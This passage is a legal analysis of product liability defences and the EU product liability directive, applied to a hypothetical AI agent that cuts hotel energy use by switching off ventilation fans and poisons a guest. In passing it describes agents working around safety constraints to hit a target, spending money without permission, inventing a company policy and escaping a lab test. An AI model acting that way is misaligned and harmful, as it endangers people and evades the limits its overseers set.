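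"Defence" is a slightly misleading name in negligence cases. The Fifth Circuit described the rule as a standard of conduct, under which a contractor who relies on the client's plans has usually behaved reasonably. Other courts hold that the contractor owes third parties no duty to check the plans, so a judge can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. English negligence law has no separate defence of this name, so an English court would treat the client's instructions as part of the evidence on whether the developer took reasonable care.

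### Two cases about who made the decision

In April 1970 a car left Interstate 55 near Normal, Illinois, and hit an exit sign post. The crash killed two occupants and seriously injured the other three. The sign's two steel posts together weighed 2,325 pounds and stood in concrete. The victims argued that Fosco, the contractor, should have used posts that break away on impact, but the state had specified the design and Fosco had followed it exactly.

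The Illinois Supreme Court ruled for Fosco in *Hunt v. Blasius* (1978). The victims argued that Fosco should have used its own judgment about the posts. The lower courts had relied on the old rule that a contractor's liability ends when the client accepts the work. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning but reached the same result, because a contractor owes strangers no duty to judge plans it has merely agreed to follow.

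The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Castaldo v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Co* (1977) concerned a decision that neither defendant had made. An employee of Allied Chemical was trying to replace a broken thermometer in a tank of toxic liquid phenol. He wrongly believed a weld held the thermometer's casing in place. When he detached the casing, phenol sprayed out and killed him. His widow sued the steel company that had built the tank and Lummus, the engineering firm Allied had hired to design the wider plant.

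The steel company finished a standard tank in May 1965. Allied ended Lummus's role ten days later and did not choose the type of thermometer or how to install it until December. The court cleared both firms because the steel company had followed its instructions and delivered a tank with no defect, and Lummus could not be responsible for a design decision it never made.

The hotel developer itself connected the fans to the agent. If it had delivered an agent that controlled only the heating, and the chain had connected the fans a year later, its position would be much like Lummus's. The decision to stop the fans came after delivery, as in *Castaldo*, but the agent the developer had built made that decision, not the client's engineers.

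### The crane without a bell

The state specified the exit sign's design. The Fourth Circuit's *Spangler v. Kranco, Inc* (1973) is more useful to the hotel developer, because the buyer's specification did not mention the missing safety feature and the maker still won.

Joseph Spangler, a pipefitter, was working on a platform in a Reynolds Metals plant in Virginia when an overhead crane hit him. Kranco had built the crane to Reynolds's plans, which did not call for a bell or any other warning device. Spangler argued that Kranco should have fitted one anyway. The trial judge took the case away from the jury, and two of the three appeal judges agreed. They thought the need for a bell depended on where Reynolds used the crane, and that the danger was obvious to Reynolds and its staff. They also thought Kranco had acted reasonably in relying on Reynolds's industrial expertise, especially as neither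 the national safety code nor federal safety legislation required a warning device.

Judge Butzner dissented. Spangler's expert had estimated that a bell would cost about $50, on a crane that cost $35,000. Kranco's president had testified that, unless safety rules required a bell, the company left it out when the customer didn't order one, even if it knew that using the crane without it was hazardous. Butzner wanted a jury to decide whether that was careless. He also thought a customer's specification might protect a maker against the customer but not against a stranger who had never agreed to it.

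The dissent fits better with ordinary negligence law. Under the Hand formula, it is careless to leave out a $50 bell that would prevent more than $50 of expected injury. A bell on a crane that carries large coils of aluminium over people's heads would easily meet that test. But the majority's view prevailed, and later courts have often cited it.

### When the danger is too obvious

The defence fails if the client's design was so obviously dangerous that no competent maker would have followed it. This exception is narrow. In *Soave v. National Velour Corp* (2004), decided by the Supreme Court of Rhode Island, Joseph Soave had injured his knee falling from a retaining wall that had no guardrail. The builder had followed an architect's plans, which did not include one. A civil engineer swore that the missing guardrail broke the state building code and that the injury was foreseeable. The court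 still ruled for the builder, because the engineer gave no facts showing that a competent contractor would have refused to follow the plans.

A danger can therefore be foreseeable but not obvious enough to defeat the defence, which makes the defence valuable to a developer. In an ordinary negligence claim, the guest has to show that a reasonable developer would have expected the ventilation to become dangerous, but if the defence applies, the guest has to show that the danger was so obvious that no competent developer would have accepted it.

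A maker who followed the buyer's design can also be protected because the defect was obvious. In *McCabe Powers Body Co. v. Sharp* (1980), decided by the Supreme Court of Kentucky, the state had ordered a truck-mounted lift whose bucket had one open side, and had warned bidders that it would refuse delivery of anything else. An electrician lost consciousness when a meter exploded, and fell 15 to 17 feet through the open side. The court held that a maker who follows the buyer's plans is ordinarily protected if the alleged defect is "open and obvious". The electrician and his partner had used the bucket for more than three years, so they almost certainly knew about the open side. The court accepted, however, that some designs are so dangerous that a maker should refuse to build them or should warn users.

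The Supreme Court of Kentucky expressly left open what happens when the defect is concealed. The hotel case would raise that question, because carbon monoxide has no colour or smell and a sleeping guest cannot know that a fan has stopped. The developer could not use the reasoning that succeeded in the crane and bucket cases, that the people nearby could see the danger for themselves.

### The split over strict liability

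Most American courts that have considered the defence in strict liability claims allow it, but MGC Law names New Jersey, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin as states where courts have rejected it.

The minority reasons that strict liability requires only that the product was defective when it left the maker's control. Having followed the client's specification is no defence, because it shows only that the maker was not at fault, and strict liability does not depend on fault. The Fifth Circuit had taken this view of Texas law in an earlier case about a defective shell, *Challoner v. Day & Zimmermann*. The plaintiff had to show that the product was at some point within the defendant's control, but not that the defendant had caused the defect. Of the decisions that MGC Law cites for the four states, only New Jersey's comes from the state's highest court. Federal judges applying state law decided the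 others, so those states' supreme courts could still disagree.

The majority usually replies that a firm should not be liable for a design it did not create. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire gave a more careful reply in *Bernard v. Grumman Allied Indus* (1995). A Federal Express driver hurt his knee on a steering post while climbing into a van, and sued its maker, Grumman, in strict liability alone. Federal Express had specified the van's hand-holds and sliding door. The judge let Grumman put this to the jury, because New Hampshire law tests whether a design is unreasonably dangerous and does not equate strict liability with liability without fault. New Jersey and California had gone further in removing fault from the inquiry. On this account, the courts disagree less about the defence than about what "strict liability" means.

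*Hunt* and *Castaldo* both involved strict liability claims, but they do little to settle the question because each claim failed when the court found no defect in the product. The Illinois Supreme Court said that the victims had shown only a preference for break-away posts, and that a maker has no duty to choose the safest possible design.

The split would matter in the hotel case only if the chain had dictated what to do with the fans and a court treated the agent as a product. If the developer made that choice itself, it cannot rely on the client's design as a defence in any state.

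### The government contractor defence

Federal law gives a separate defence to firms that build military equipment. In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch would not open against the water pressure because it opened outwards. A jury awarded him $725,000.

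In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the majority held that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

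The first two conditions ensure that a government officer, and not just the contractor, considered the feature in question. The third removes an incentive to hide dangers. Without it, a contractor could lose the contract by disclosing a danger but would risk nothing by keeping quiet. The jury decides whether a contractor has met the conditions, and the Supreme Court sent the case back because it was unclear whether the appeals court had respected this.

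The reasons for the defence don't apply to a hotel chain. Choosing military equipment can mean trading safety against effectiveness in combat, and Congress has protected the government from being sued over such choices. If injured people could sue the contractors instead, the government would end up paying through higher prices. A hotel chain has no comparable immunity, so the developer could not use this defence when its client is an ordinary business.

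*Boyle* is still useful for comparison, because it sets out when a client's approval counts as the client's own decision. The U.S. Supreme Court did not adopt a stricter test that would have denied protection to a contractor that played more than a minimal part in the design, unless it had warned of the risks and of known alternatives. A military contractor can therefore draft the dangerous design itself and still be protected, if the government reviews and approves it with the relevant knowledge. The ordinary contract specification defence usually does not protect a maker that helped with the design.

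### Whether the defences reach a silent specification

Both defences protect a maker that carried out the client's choice. If the client left the matter open, the maker made the choice itself and has no client decision to rely on.

The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in *Boyle* with an example very similar to the hotel one. Suppose the government orders an air-conditioning unit and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it, and state law requires such units to have a certain safety feature. The contractor can comply with both the contract and state law, so the contract doesn't excuse leaving the feature out. Similarly, a contractor that sells the government a stock helicopter with an outward-opening hatch isn't protected, because the government ordered the helicopter by model number and didn't specify the hatch. A developer that sells its standard agent to the hotel chain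 would be in the same position.

The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the example in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative who worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors had set off a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan, and an injured soldier sued Fluor for failing to supervise the operative. The Court refused, by six votes to three, to block the claim. In explaining *Boyle*, the majority wrote that federal law would generally not protect a contractor if the specifications "were silent as to the complained-of defect". This comment directly addresses the point at issue here, though it was not part of the ruling itself, since Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions.

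The air-conditioner example suggests asking whether the hotel developer could have met all four lines and kept the air safe. It probably could have, because a 15% saving is modest. If the developer's tests had shown that the agent could reach 15% only by stopping the fans, the chain would in effect have ordered the shut-off without knowing it. A competent firm would then have told the chain that the target was unsafe.

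#### The shredder without a dust collector

Under the ordinary defence, the decision closest to the hotel case is the Sixth Circuit's *Terry Cash-Darling v. Recycling Equipment, Inc* (2023). A recycling company wanted a bigger shredder for airbag modules, which contain explosive charges. Its manager asked Recycling Equipment for a machine similar to the existing one but tougher, which could process more material and get the smoke out of the building. Recycling Equipment had never sold a machine for shredding metal. It found a used 30-year-old shredder, added conveyors, a fan and controls, and installed the assembly.

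Nobody had discussed dust, but aluminium dust built up inside the shredder, which exploded and killed a worker, Paul Cash. Safety inspectors blamed the lack of a dust-collection system. The trial judge ended the case after accepting that the buyer had designed the machine, but the appeals court reversed that decision.

The Sixth Circuit said that the defence normally requires detailed plans for how to build the product. In an earlier case where the maker succeeded, General Motors had supplied 85 pages of specifications. In *Bynum*, the army had supplied more than 2,500 sheets of drawings and had to approve every change. Cash's employer supplied only a few requirements and left the rest to the seller. The court noted that another manufacturer, given the same requirements, might have sold a machine with different features.

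That observation is a good way to tell whether a client has supplied a design. If the hotel chain gave its four-line specification to ten developers, it would get ten different agents. Some would leave the fans on a timetable, some would only recommend changes for staff to make, and some would do what this one did. The differences would come from the developers' own choices.

*Cash-Darling* is a limited precedent. The court decided only that a jury should hear the case, and it assumed without deciding that Tennessee recognises the defence. There was also some evidence that the seller had thought about dust, because its invoice listed a dust collector that the machine did not have. There is no similar document against the hotel developer.

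#### Why Spangler came out differently

If silence leaves the choice to the maker, Kranco arguably should have lost. One explanation for why it didn't is that someone who draws a whole crane has decided what the crane consists of, so a missing bell looks like part of the plan, whereas someone who asks for a 15% energy saving hasn't decided how to achieve it. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island quoted a description of the rule that makes the same distinction. To use the defence, a contractor must have carried out the owner's plans "without any discretion".

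This explanation is only partly convincing. Kranco could have added a $50 bell without changing anything Reynolds had drawn, so, like the maker of the air conditioner, it could have met both the contract and a duty to strangers. A court that took that reasoning seriously might well decide the case differently today. Even if *Spangler* is right, the hotel developer needs more than that decision, because Reynolds knew its own plant and could see that the crane was silent, while the hotel chain had no reason to know that the agent would turn off the ventilation.

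### The argument that the client took over safety

The developer still has a good argument. The chain wrote two constraints into the specification, and one of them, the line about fire alarms, concerned only safety. When a client has thought about danger and listed the risks it wants controlled, the developer may reasonably rely on that list. The chain also owned the boilers and knew where the guests slept. If the developer had to find everything missing from the list, it would be liable for the chain's misjudgments while being paid only for software.

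*Soave* is the best authority for this argument. The Rhode Island Supreme Court thought it unfair to make builders guarantee the plans they receive, and it protected the builder even though the danger came from an omission in the plans.

The hotel developer also has a weaker argument than the builder in that case, because trained people whose job was to think about guardrails had looked at the builder's wall before and after it was built. National Velour, the owner, had hired architects, and the builder had no part in their design. The city had issued a building permit, and an inspector had approved the finished work. Nobody with a similar job had looked at the hotel agent. The chain's staff wrote down a target and the limits that occurred to them, and relied on the developer to turn these into a working system.

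A list of limits restricts a design but doesn't complete it. The chain prohibited the agent from letting rooms get cold or disabling fire alarms, but it did not choose among the thousands of remaining ways to save energy. The developer let the agent choose, which was a design decision. The usual reason for protecting contractors is that they know less about design than their clients. That reason doesn't apply here, because the chain came to the developer for an agent it could not build itself.

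The argument would be much stronger if the chain had given safety design to someone qualified. Suppose a ventilation engineer working for the chain had written a full set of operating limits, and the chain had told the developer to use only those limits. The developer would then resemble the builder in *Soave* and could fairly say that safety design was someone else's work.

### Three versions of the hotel contract

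#### The chain dictates the schedule

If the chain had ordered the agent to stop the fans from midnight to six, the developer would have been carrying out the chain's own choice and could have used the defence in most states that recognise it. The guest would then have had to show that the schedule was so obviously dangerous that no competent developer would have accepted it.

That case would be closely contested. Many offices turn their ventilation down at night, and a general software firm might not have found the request odd. But people sleep in hotel rooms, published standards set minimum airflows for them, and a specialist in building controls would be expected to know this. The Fifth Circuit noted that special knowledge can raise the standard for a contractor. If the developer also knew that the hotel had a fuel-burning boiler indoors, its defence would be weak. In New Jersey or another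 minority state, the chain's order would not protect the developer from a strict liability claim if the agent counted as a product.

The developer would also have to follow the schedule exactly. If the chain had ordered a six-hour stop and the agent kept the fans off for nine, the extra three hours would not be part of the chain's design.

#### The chain rejects a minimum airflow

If the developer proposes a minimum airflow and the chain deletes it, the chain has considered ventilation, so the developer can say that the chain decided to leave out the limit. This would probably be the developer's best defence if the chain understood what it was giving up.

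Much depends on the wording of the proposal. If it was just a line in a price list, "minimum airflow, $40,000", the chain may have thought it was declining a comfort feature. If it explained that the agent might otherwise stop the ventilation while guests slept, letting boiler fumes build up, the chain made an informed choice. The warning condition in *Boyle* is also meant to ensure an informed choice, but it covers only dangers the supplier actually knows about.

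But the proposal also shows that the developer knew of the danger. In *Spangler*, a Kranco representative testified that he had suggested a warning device to Reynolds four months before the accident. Reynolds's staff disputed this, and the Fourth Circuit thought it made no difference, because Reynolds could see the hazard. Judge Butzner treated the testimony as evidence against Kranco. A judge in the hotel case might well side with Butzner, since the people at risk could not see the danger.

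The chain's refusal would also cover only the one safeguard it declined. The chain did not tell the developer to let the agent switch the fans off. The developer could have left the fans on their old timetable at no extra cost, and its contract would have allowed that if the agent could still reach the energy target.

#### Nobody mentions ventilation

As in *Cash-Darling*, the client named some results it wanted and one or two worries, and the supplier decided how to achieve those results. The chain didn't choose to stop the fans, approve a design that would stop them, or turn down a safeguard against it, so an American court would probably not apply the contract specification defence. The guest would still have to prove negligence or a defect, but under the ordinary rules, without having to show that the danger was obvious.

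(Whether the chain must share the loss because its specification was inadequate is a matter between the two firms.)

### Suppliers of parts

The model maker has a different defence, that it supplied only a part. In the United States the main source is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. A firm that sells a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

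- The component was itself defective, and its defect caused the harm.
- The firm substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The Sixth Circuit quoted Tennessee's version of the second rule in *Cash-Darling*, where Cash's estate argued that Recycling Equipment had done this. The official comments to section 5 explain that a supplier does not substantially participate merely by giving technical advice about a component or building it to the buyer's specifications, but can do so by helping to design the finished product around it.

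The rule can also clear a manufacturer when a client insists on a particular part. In *Canouse v. Keiper Recaro Seating, Inc* (2001), a bus driver claimed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware that her seat had injured her. Her employer, a transit agency, had tested seats from two manufacturers, chosen one, and invited bids for buses fitted with it. The court cleared the bus maker, which had neither designed nor chosen the seat. It contrasted the bus maker with a manufacturer that selects its own components and must take care in doing so.

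If the hotel chain had insisted on a particular language model, the application developer could make the same argument about faults in that model. The argument would not cover the decision to connect the model to the fans without setting a minimum speed. Application developers usually choose the model themselves, and are then responsible for choosing it with care.

#### The European exemption

Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's new product liability law, makes component makers liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Article 11(1)(f) exempts a component maker if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions its manufacturer gave the component maker.

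The exemption in Article 11(1)(f) protects a supplier that followed the instructions of the firm making the finished product, but not a firm that made a finished product to its customer's instructions. The closest defence Article 11 offers that firm covers defects that result from complying with legal requirements, and the hotel chain's four lines are not legal requirements. The developer could use Article 11(1)(f) only if its agent were a component of someone else's product, as it might be if a manufacturer of ventilation units had ordered the agent for use in its own equipment. English law has a similar exemption in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the defect must be wholly attributable to the design of the finished product or to its producer's instructions.

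#### When a general-purpose model is a component

The directive defines a component broadly, as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service integrated into a product or interconnected with it. A language model inside the hotel agent should therefore qualify, even if it runs on its maker's servers. Section 5 does not mention software, but the comparison with an engine or a valve is natural, because the application developer buys the model, combines it with instructions and tools, and sells the result as a different product.

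On the facts of the hotel case, the component rules favour the model maker. A model that suggests turning off unused equipment is doing something useful in many settings, and it became dangerous here because the developer gave it control of the fans with no minimum. The defect seems to lie in the agent's design. The model maker would have more trouble in at least three situations:

- The developer set a minimum airflow and the model found a way around it. The guest could then argue that the model itself was defective.
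- The model maker's engineers helped to decide which equipment the agent would control, which could be substantial participation.
- The chain used a general assistant that the model maker sold directly, and simply gave it the building's passwords and an energy target. With no other firm's product around it, the model and its software would be the finished product.

The first situation could be hard to prove. As the CheatBench tests showed, a model's behaviour depends partly on the software around it, so each firm can blame the other's part. An engineer can usually remove a failed valve from a machine and test it alone, but testing a model without the rest of the agent may not reproduce the failure.

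### AI cases so far

No court appears to have ruled on the contract specification defence in a case about an AI agent. The existing decisions concern cranes, tanks, signs, walls and vehicles, which do not decide how to carry out a task. The component rules have come up in at least one AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot heavily before his suicide. She alleged that Google had helped to integrate its language model into the chatbot, and a federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue Google as the maker of a component part. The ruling came before any trial, so the judge decided only that the claim was legally possible if her allegations were true.

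## Liability for a defective design without proof of fault

A guest who cannot prove that the developer was careless may still be able to sue under strict product liability, where the issue is whether the agent itself was defective.

The developer's reply that the agent did what the chain specified addresses a manufacturing defect, not a design defect, and American law treats the two separately. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a bad weld in one boiler out of a thousand. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it. Evidence that the agent met all four lines of the specification may show that nothing went wrong in producing it, but if the guest's complaint is about the design, that evidence shows only that all ten hotels received the same dangerous agent.

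The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes a similar distinction. Courts judge a product by the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not by its fitness for use. An agent that cuts energy use by 15% is fit for the chain's use, but that doesn't determine whether it is defective. The chain's satisfaction with its safety doesn't settle the question either, because the chain is only one member of the public.

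### Two American tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test seems to help the guest's claim, since anyone who books a hotel room expects the air in it to be safe to breathe. American courts have long allowed bystanders to bring such claims, so it doesn't matter that the guest never bought or used the agent.

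Courts are wary of applying this test to complicated machines. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a collision pushed a wheel into the floor of a car and broke the driver's ankles. The California Supreme Court held that jurors may rely on consumer expectations only where they know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. People know that a car shouldn't explode while idling at a stoplight, but few know how a wheel bracket should behave in a crash at a particular angle. The developer in the hotel case would argue that ordinary guests don't know how software should balance airflow against energy use. The guest would reply that people know a bedroom shouldn't fill with gas even if they don't understand the software.

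The alternative is the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving that alternative out made the product not reasonably safe. States differ on which test they use and who has to prove what. California allows either test, and under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

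The risk-utility test involves much the same factors as the Hand formula, and the Restatement's version counts only foreseeable risks, so critics have some reason to call it negligence under another name. But the jury compares the agent with a safer one, and evidence of what the developer's engineers knew or how hard they worked matters much less.

### The missing constraint as the safer design

The guest's lawyers would propose the ventilation minimum missing from the specification as the alternative design. They would first have to show that the developer could have built it at the time. That should be easy, because engineers were setting minimum fan speeds long before anyone used language models to control buildings, and published standards already gave airflow rates for hotel bedrooms.

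They would then have to address the cost, which includes any loss of performance as well as the $40,000 assumed earlier. Suppose that half speed would have kept the air safe, and that stopping the fans at night supplied 4 points of the 15% saving, with 1 point from the fans' own electricity and 3 from not having to heat outdoor air. A fan's power use falls roughly with the cube of its speed, so at half speed it uses about an eighth of the electricity and brings in about half the outdoor air. The agent would therefore have kept about 0.9 points of the fan saving and 1.5 points of the heating saving, for a total saving of 13.4%.

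The developer would object that 13.4% breaks its contract with the chain. That is an issue between those two parties, but the guest's claim depends on a comparison of two designs, and a jury could easily find the slightly less efficient one reasonable. If the ventilation minimum had instead eliminated nearly all the savings, the developer could argue that the guest was proposing a different and much less useful product. For the same reason, the guest's lawyers would probably prefer to propose a ventilation minimum rather than an agent that only makes recommendations to staff.

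The alternative also must not create a worse danger than the one it removes. Fans can spread smoke, so the minimum would have to stop applying whenever the fire alarm system shut the ventilation down.

#### Whether the agent would have found another way to cause harm

With most products, an engineer can add a guard and assume that the rest of the machine will behave as before. An agent with an energy target may work around the guard. If it can't stop the fans, it might close the dampers and save a similar amount of energy, with similar results for the guest. The developer could then argue that the proposed constraint would not have prevented the injury.

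The guest's experts could test this by rerunning the agent in, say, 1,000 simulations of the night, with the same weather and boiler leak but a minimum fan speed. If the air becomes dangerous in 20 of the runs, the minimum would very probably have protected the guest. If it becomes dangerous in 600, the poisoning would probably have happened anyway, and the lawyers need a better alternative, such as a limit on measured airflow. The experts would need the same version of the underlying model, and model makers retire old versions, so the guest's lawyers should ask early for it to be preserved.

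An agent that asks staff for help when it is unsure would be a less convincing alternative design than a separate fan controller that ignores any command below a set speed. The controller doesn't depend on the agent recognising that it needs help. Shapira and colleagues placed the agents in their study at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, meaning that the agents could carry out parts of a task alone but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person.

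### Whether an AI agent is a product

This assumes that American product liability law applies to the agent. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that American jurisdictions have typically classified standalone software as a service rather than a product, partly because physical harm is hard to attribute to the software itself. Haykel argues that this reason is weaker for AI agents, because developers build them to act in the world. The hotel agent, for example, turned off a real fan.

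The hotel chain commissioned the agent, so the developer could also argue that it provided a professional service, like an architect who draws plans for one client. Strict liability developed around mass-produced goods, and courts don't normally apply it to professional services. The argument would be weak if the developer sold nearly the same agent to every client and changed only the targets. It would be weaker still if the agent came in a wall-mounted control box, since courts more readily treat a physical device and its software as one product.

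In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case about a chatbot user's suicide, the judge ruled in May 2025 that the chatbot app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in its conversations. The ruling allowed product liability claims to continue but did not decide whether the app was defective. The distinction would help the hotel guest, whose complaint is about a fan rather than anything the agent wrote.

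*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a jury verdict in August 2025, when the jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. According to Haykel, it was the first time an American jury had held a carmaker liable for an Autopilot-related crash. The case doesn't settle whether standalone software is a product, because a car plainly is one. The driver's failure to supervise was also an important issue at trial, whereas nobody was supervising the hotel agent at two in the morning.

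*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint Edelson PC filed in San Francisco in April, is closer to the guest's position because the claimant was not the user. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former partner's delusions and produced dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he used to harass her. It also alleges that OpenAI restored his account after an automated safety system had deactivated it. The claims include strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn. These are allegations, not findings, and the user's deliberate conduct would complicate causation in a way the hotel case does not.

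#### Proposed legislation

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would give developers immunity for errors their systems make when licensed professionals use them, provided the developers publish detailed documentation and avoid reckless or fraudulent conduct. It would probably not cover an agent that a hotel chain runs without such a professional, but a developer might try to claim immunity if a licensed engineer operated the agent.

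California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, would let private organisations certify developers after an audit. Certification would give a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Haykel warns that the certifiers would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient. The audits would also concentrate on large risks such as cyberattacks, so in the hotel case a certificate could protect the developer from the guest's claim even though no auditor had looked at the ventilation.

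The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims under federal law.

### The European directive

American courts are divided on whether software is a product. The European Union's product liability directive defines it as one, whether it runs on the client's own computers or on the developer's servers. The directive covers an agent that controls ventilation fans but not an e-book with bad advice about ventilation, because information is not a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity.

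The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the start date from 10 December. Older agents remain under the 1985 directive. But if an update or continued learning substantially modifies an older agent, the modified version counts as a new product from that point.

The developer of the hotel chain's agent is a manufacturer under these rules, even if it built the agent for only one client. The chain might be one too, because the European Union's definition includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured", and the chain had this agent designed. A court could limit those words to firms that market the product as their own, but their ordinary meaning seems wide enough to include a client that commissions an agent.

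#### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, and the directive lists several that would matter in the hotel:

| Circumstance | How it applies to the agent |
|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable use | The developer supplied the agent for buildings where people sleep |
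| Other products likely to be used with it | Some hotels have fuel-burning boilers, and the fans help to clear fumes |
| Any ability to keep learning | If the agent changes its strategy after release, its design must still prevent dangerous behaviour |
| Product safety requirements | A binding rule on ventilation controls would count for more than a voluntary standard |
| When it left the manufacturer's control | A developer that can still send updates keeps control, so a court can consider the agent's safety after delivery |

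The guest doesn't have to produce an alternative design, but a cheap ventilation minimum would be good evidence of the safety people could expect. A safer agent released later would not by itself prove a defect.

The preamble says that a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for any harm that follows, which comes close to answering the hotel developer's main argument. A preamble guides courts but doesn't create separate rules, and this passage mainly concerns products that learn after release. The guest would still have to establish a defect. Even so, a developer that left its agent free to find its own energy savings would struggle to use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse.

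A warning would not protect the developer of a defective agent from liability either. The European Union's legislators said that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A contract also can't limit what the developer owes the guest under the directive.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The guest begins with almost no information about the agent. If the guest shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as activity logs and test results. The developer may also have to compile new documents from its records. The court must keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

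The guest normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the European Union requires courts to presume some of this in certain situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose. The court presumes a defect.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The court presumes a defect.
- The injury came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in ordinary use. The court presumes a defect.
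- The agent is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. The court presumes causation.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the guest shows that a defect or causal link is likely. The court presumes whichever of them the guest cannot prove.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. A fan turning off is not obviously a malfunction, so the presumption about technical complexity is probably the guest's best option. The guest would not have to explain how the model works or why that makes proof difficult. If the court accepted that the lack of a ventilation minimum was a defect, carbon monoxide poisoning would be the sort of injury one would expect from it.

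#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the developer knew. This standard is therefore harder to meet than the negligence standard, which excuses a developer for missing a defect that a reasonable firm might also have missed.

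The hotel developer's defence would almost certainly fail, because heating engineers already understood the danger of running a boiler without enough ventilation, and an ordinary simulation would have revealed the shut-off. The defence would suit the hypothetical case of the unknown reaction in the duct lining.

The developer also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after delivery, if the cause was software still under its control. Suppose the agent ran the fans safely for six months, then began stopping them after the developer installed a new version of the underlying model. The developer would be liable for the new defect as well.

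### How far member states have got

Most directives take effect through national laws, and progress on passing them has been uneven. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months left before the deadline. Twelve states had draft legislation, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

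Germany has since joined the states that are ready. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the necessary law in October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

If Spain misses the deadline, a guest poisoned there might have to rely on the older national rules, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Spanish courts would have to interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible, but they might not be able to read them as covering standalone software.

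National laws will also differ where the directive allows it. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that nine states were keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft left it out. Under that draft, the developer might have to pay even in the duct lining case. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for technically difficult cases easier to use, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

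The United Kingdom will have two systems. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the directive by the same deadline as member states. England keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. If the hotel chain ran the same cloud-based agent in Belfast and Liverpool, a guest in Belfast could have a strict liability claim that a guest in Liverpool would not have.

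### Which losses count

The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It compensates only human beings, and excludes property used solely for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Under the directive, the hotel guest could claim medical costs and wages lost through illness, but the chain could not recover bookings it lost after the accident.

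The rules do not cover purely financial harm, or breaches of privacy and discrimination that cause no covered damage. American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial loss. One reason is that such losses can spread without clear limit, from the hotel to its suppliers to their employees. Another is that businesses can often deal with them in contracts.

This leaves out many of the mistakes agents are likely to make. Haykel describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, and how a customer service chatbot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, invented a company policy that led many customers to cancel their subscriptions. Neither incident injured anyone or damaged property. The people affected would need a claim in contract, consumer law or one of the narrow categories of negligence that cover financial loss.

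#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI systems easier to obtain and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a developer's or user's fault had caused the system's output. It could also have helped people claim for losses that product liability excludes, where national law allowed such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

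The withdrawal left another gap, for harm caused before a product is released. A manufacturer is not liable under the product directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive may therefore not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test and damages someone else's computers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament saw legislative gaps of this kind after recent incidents.

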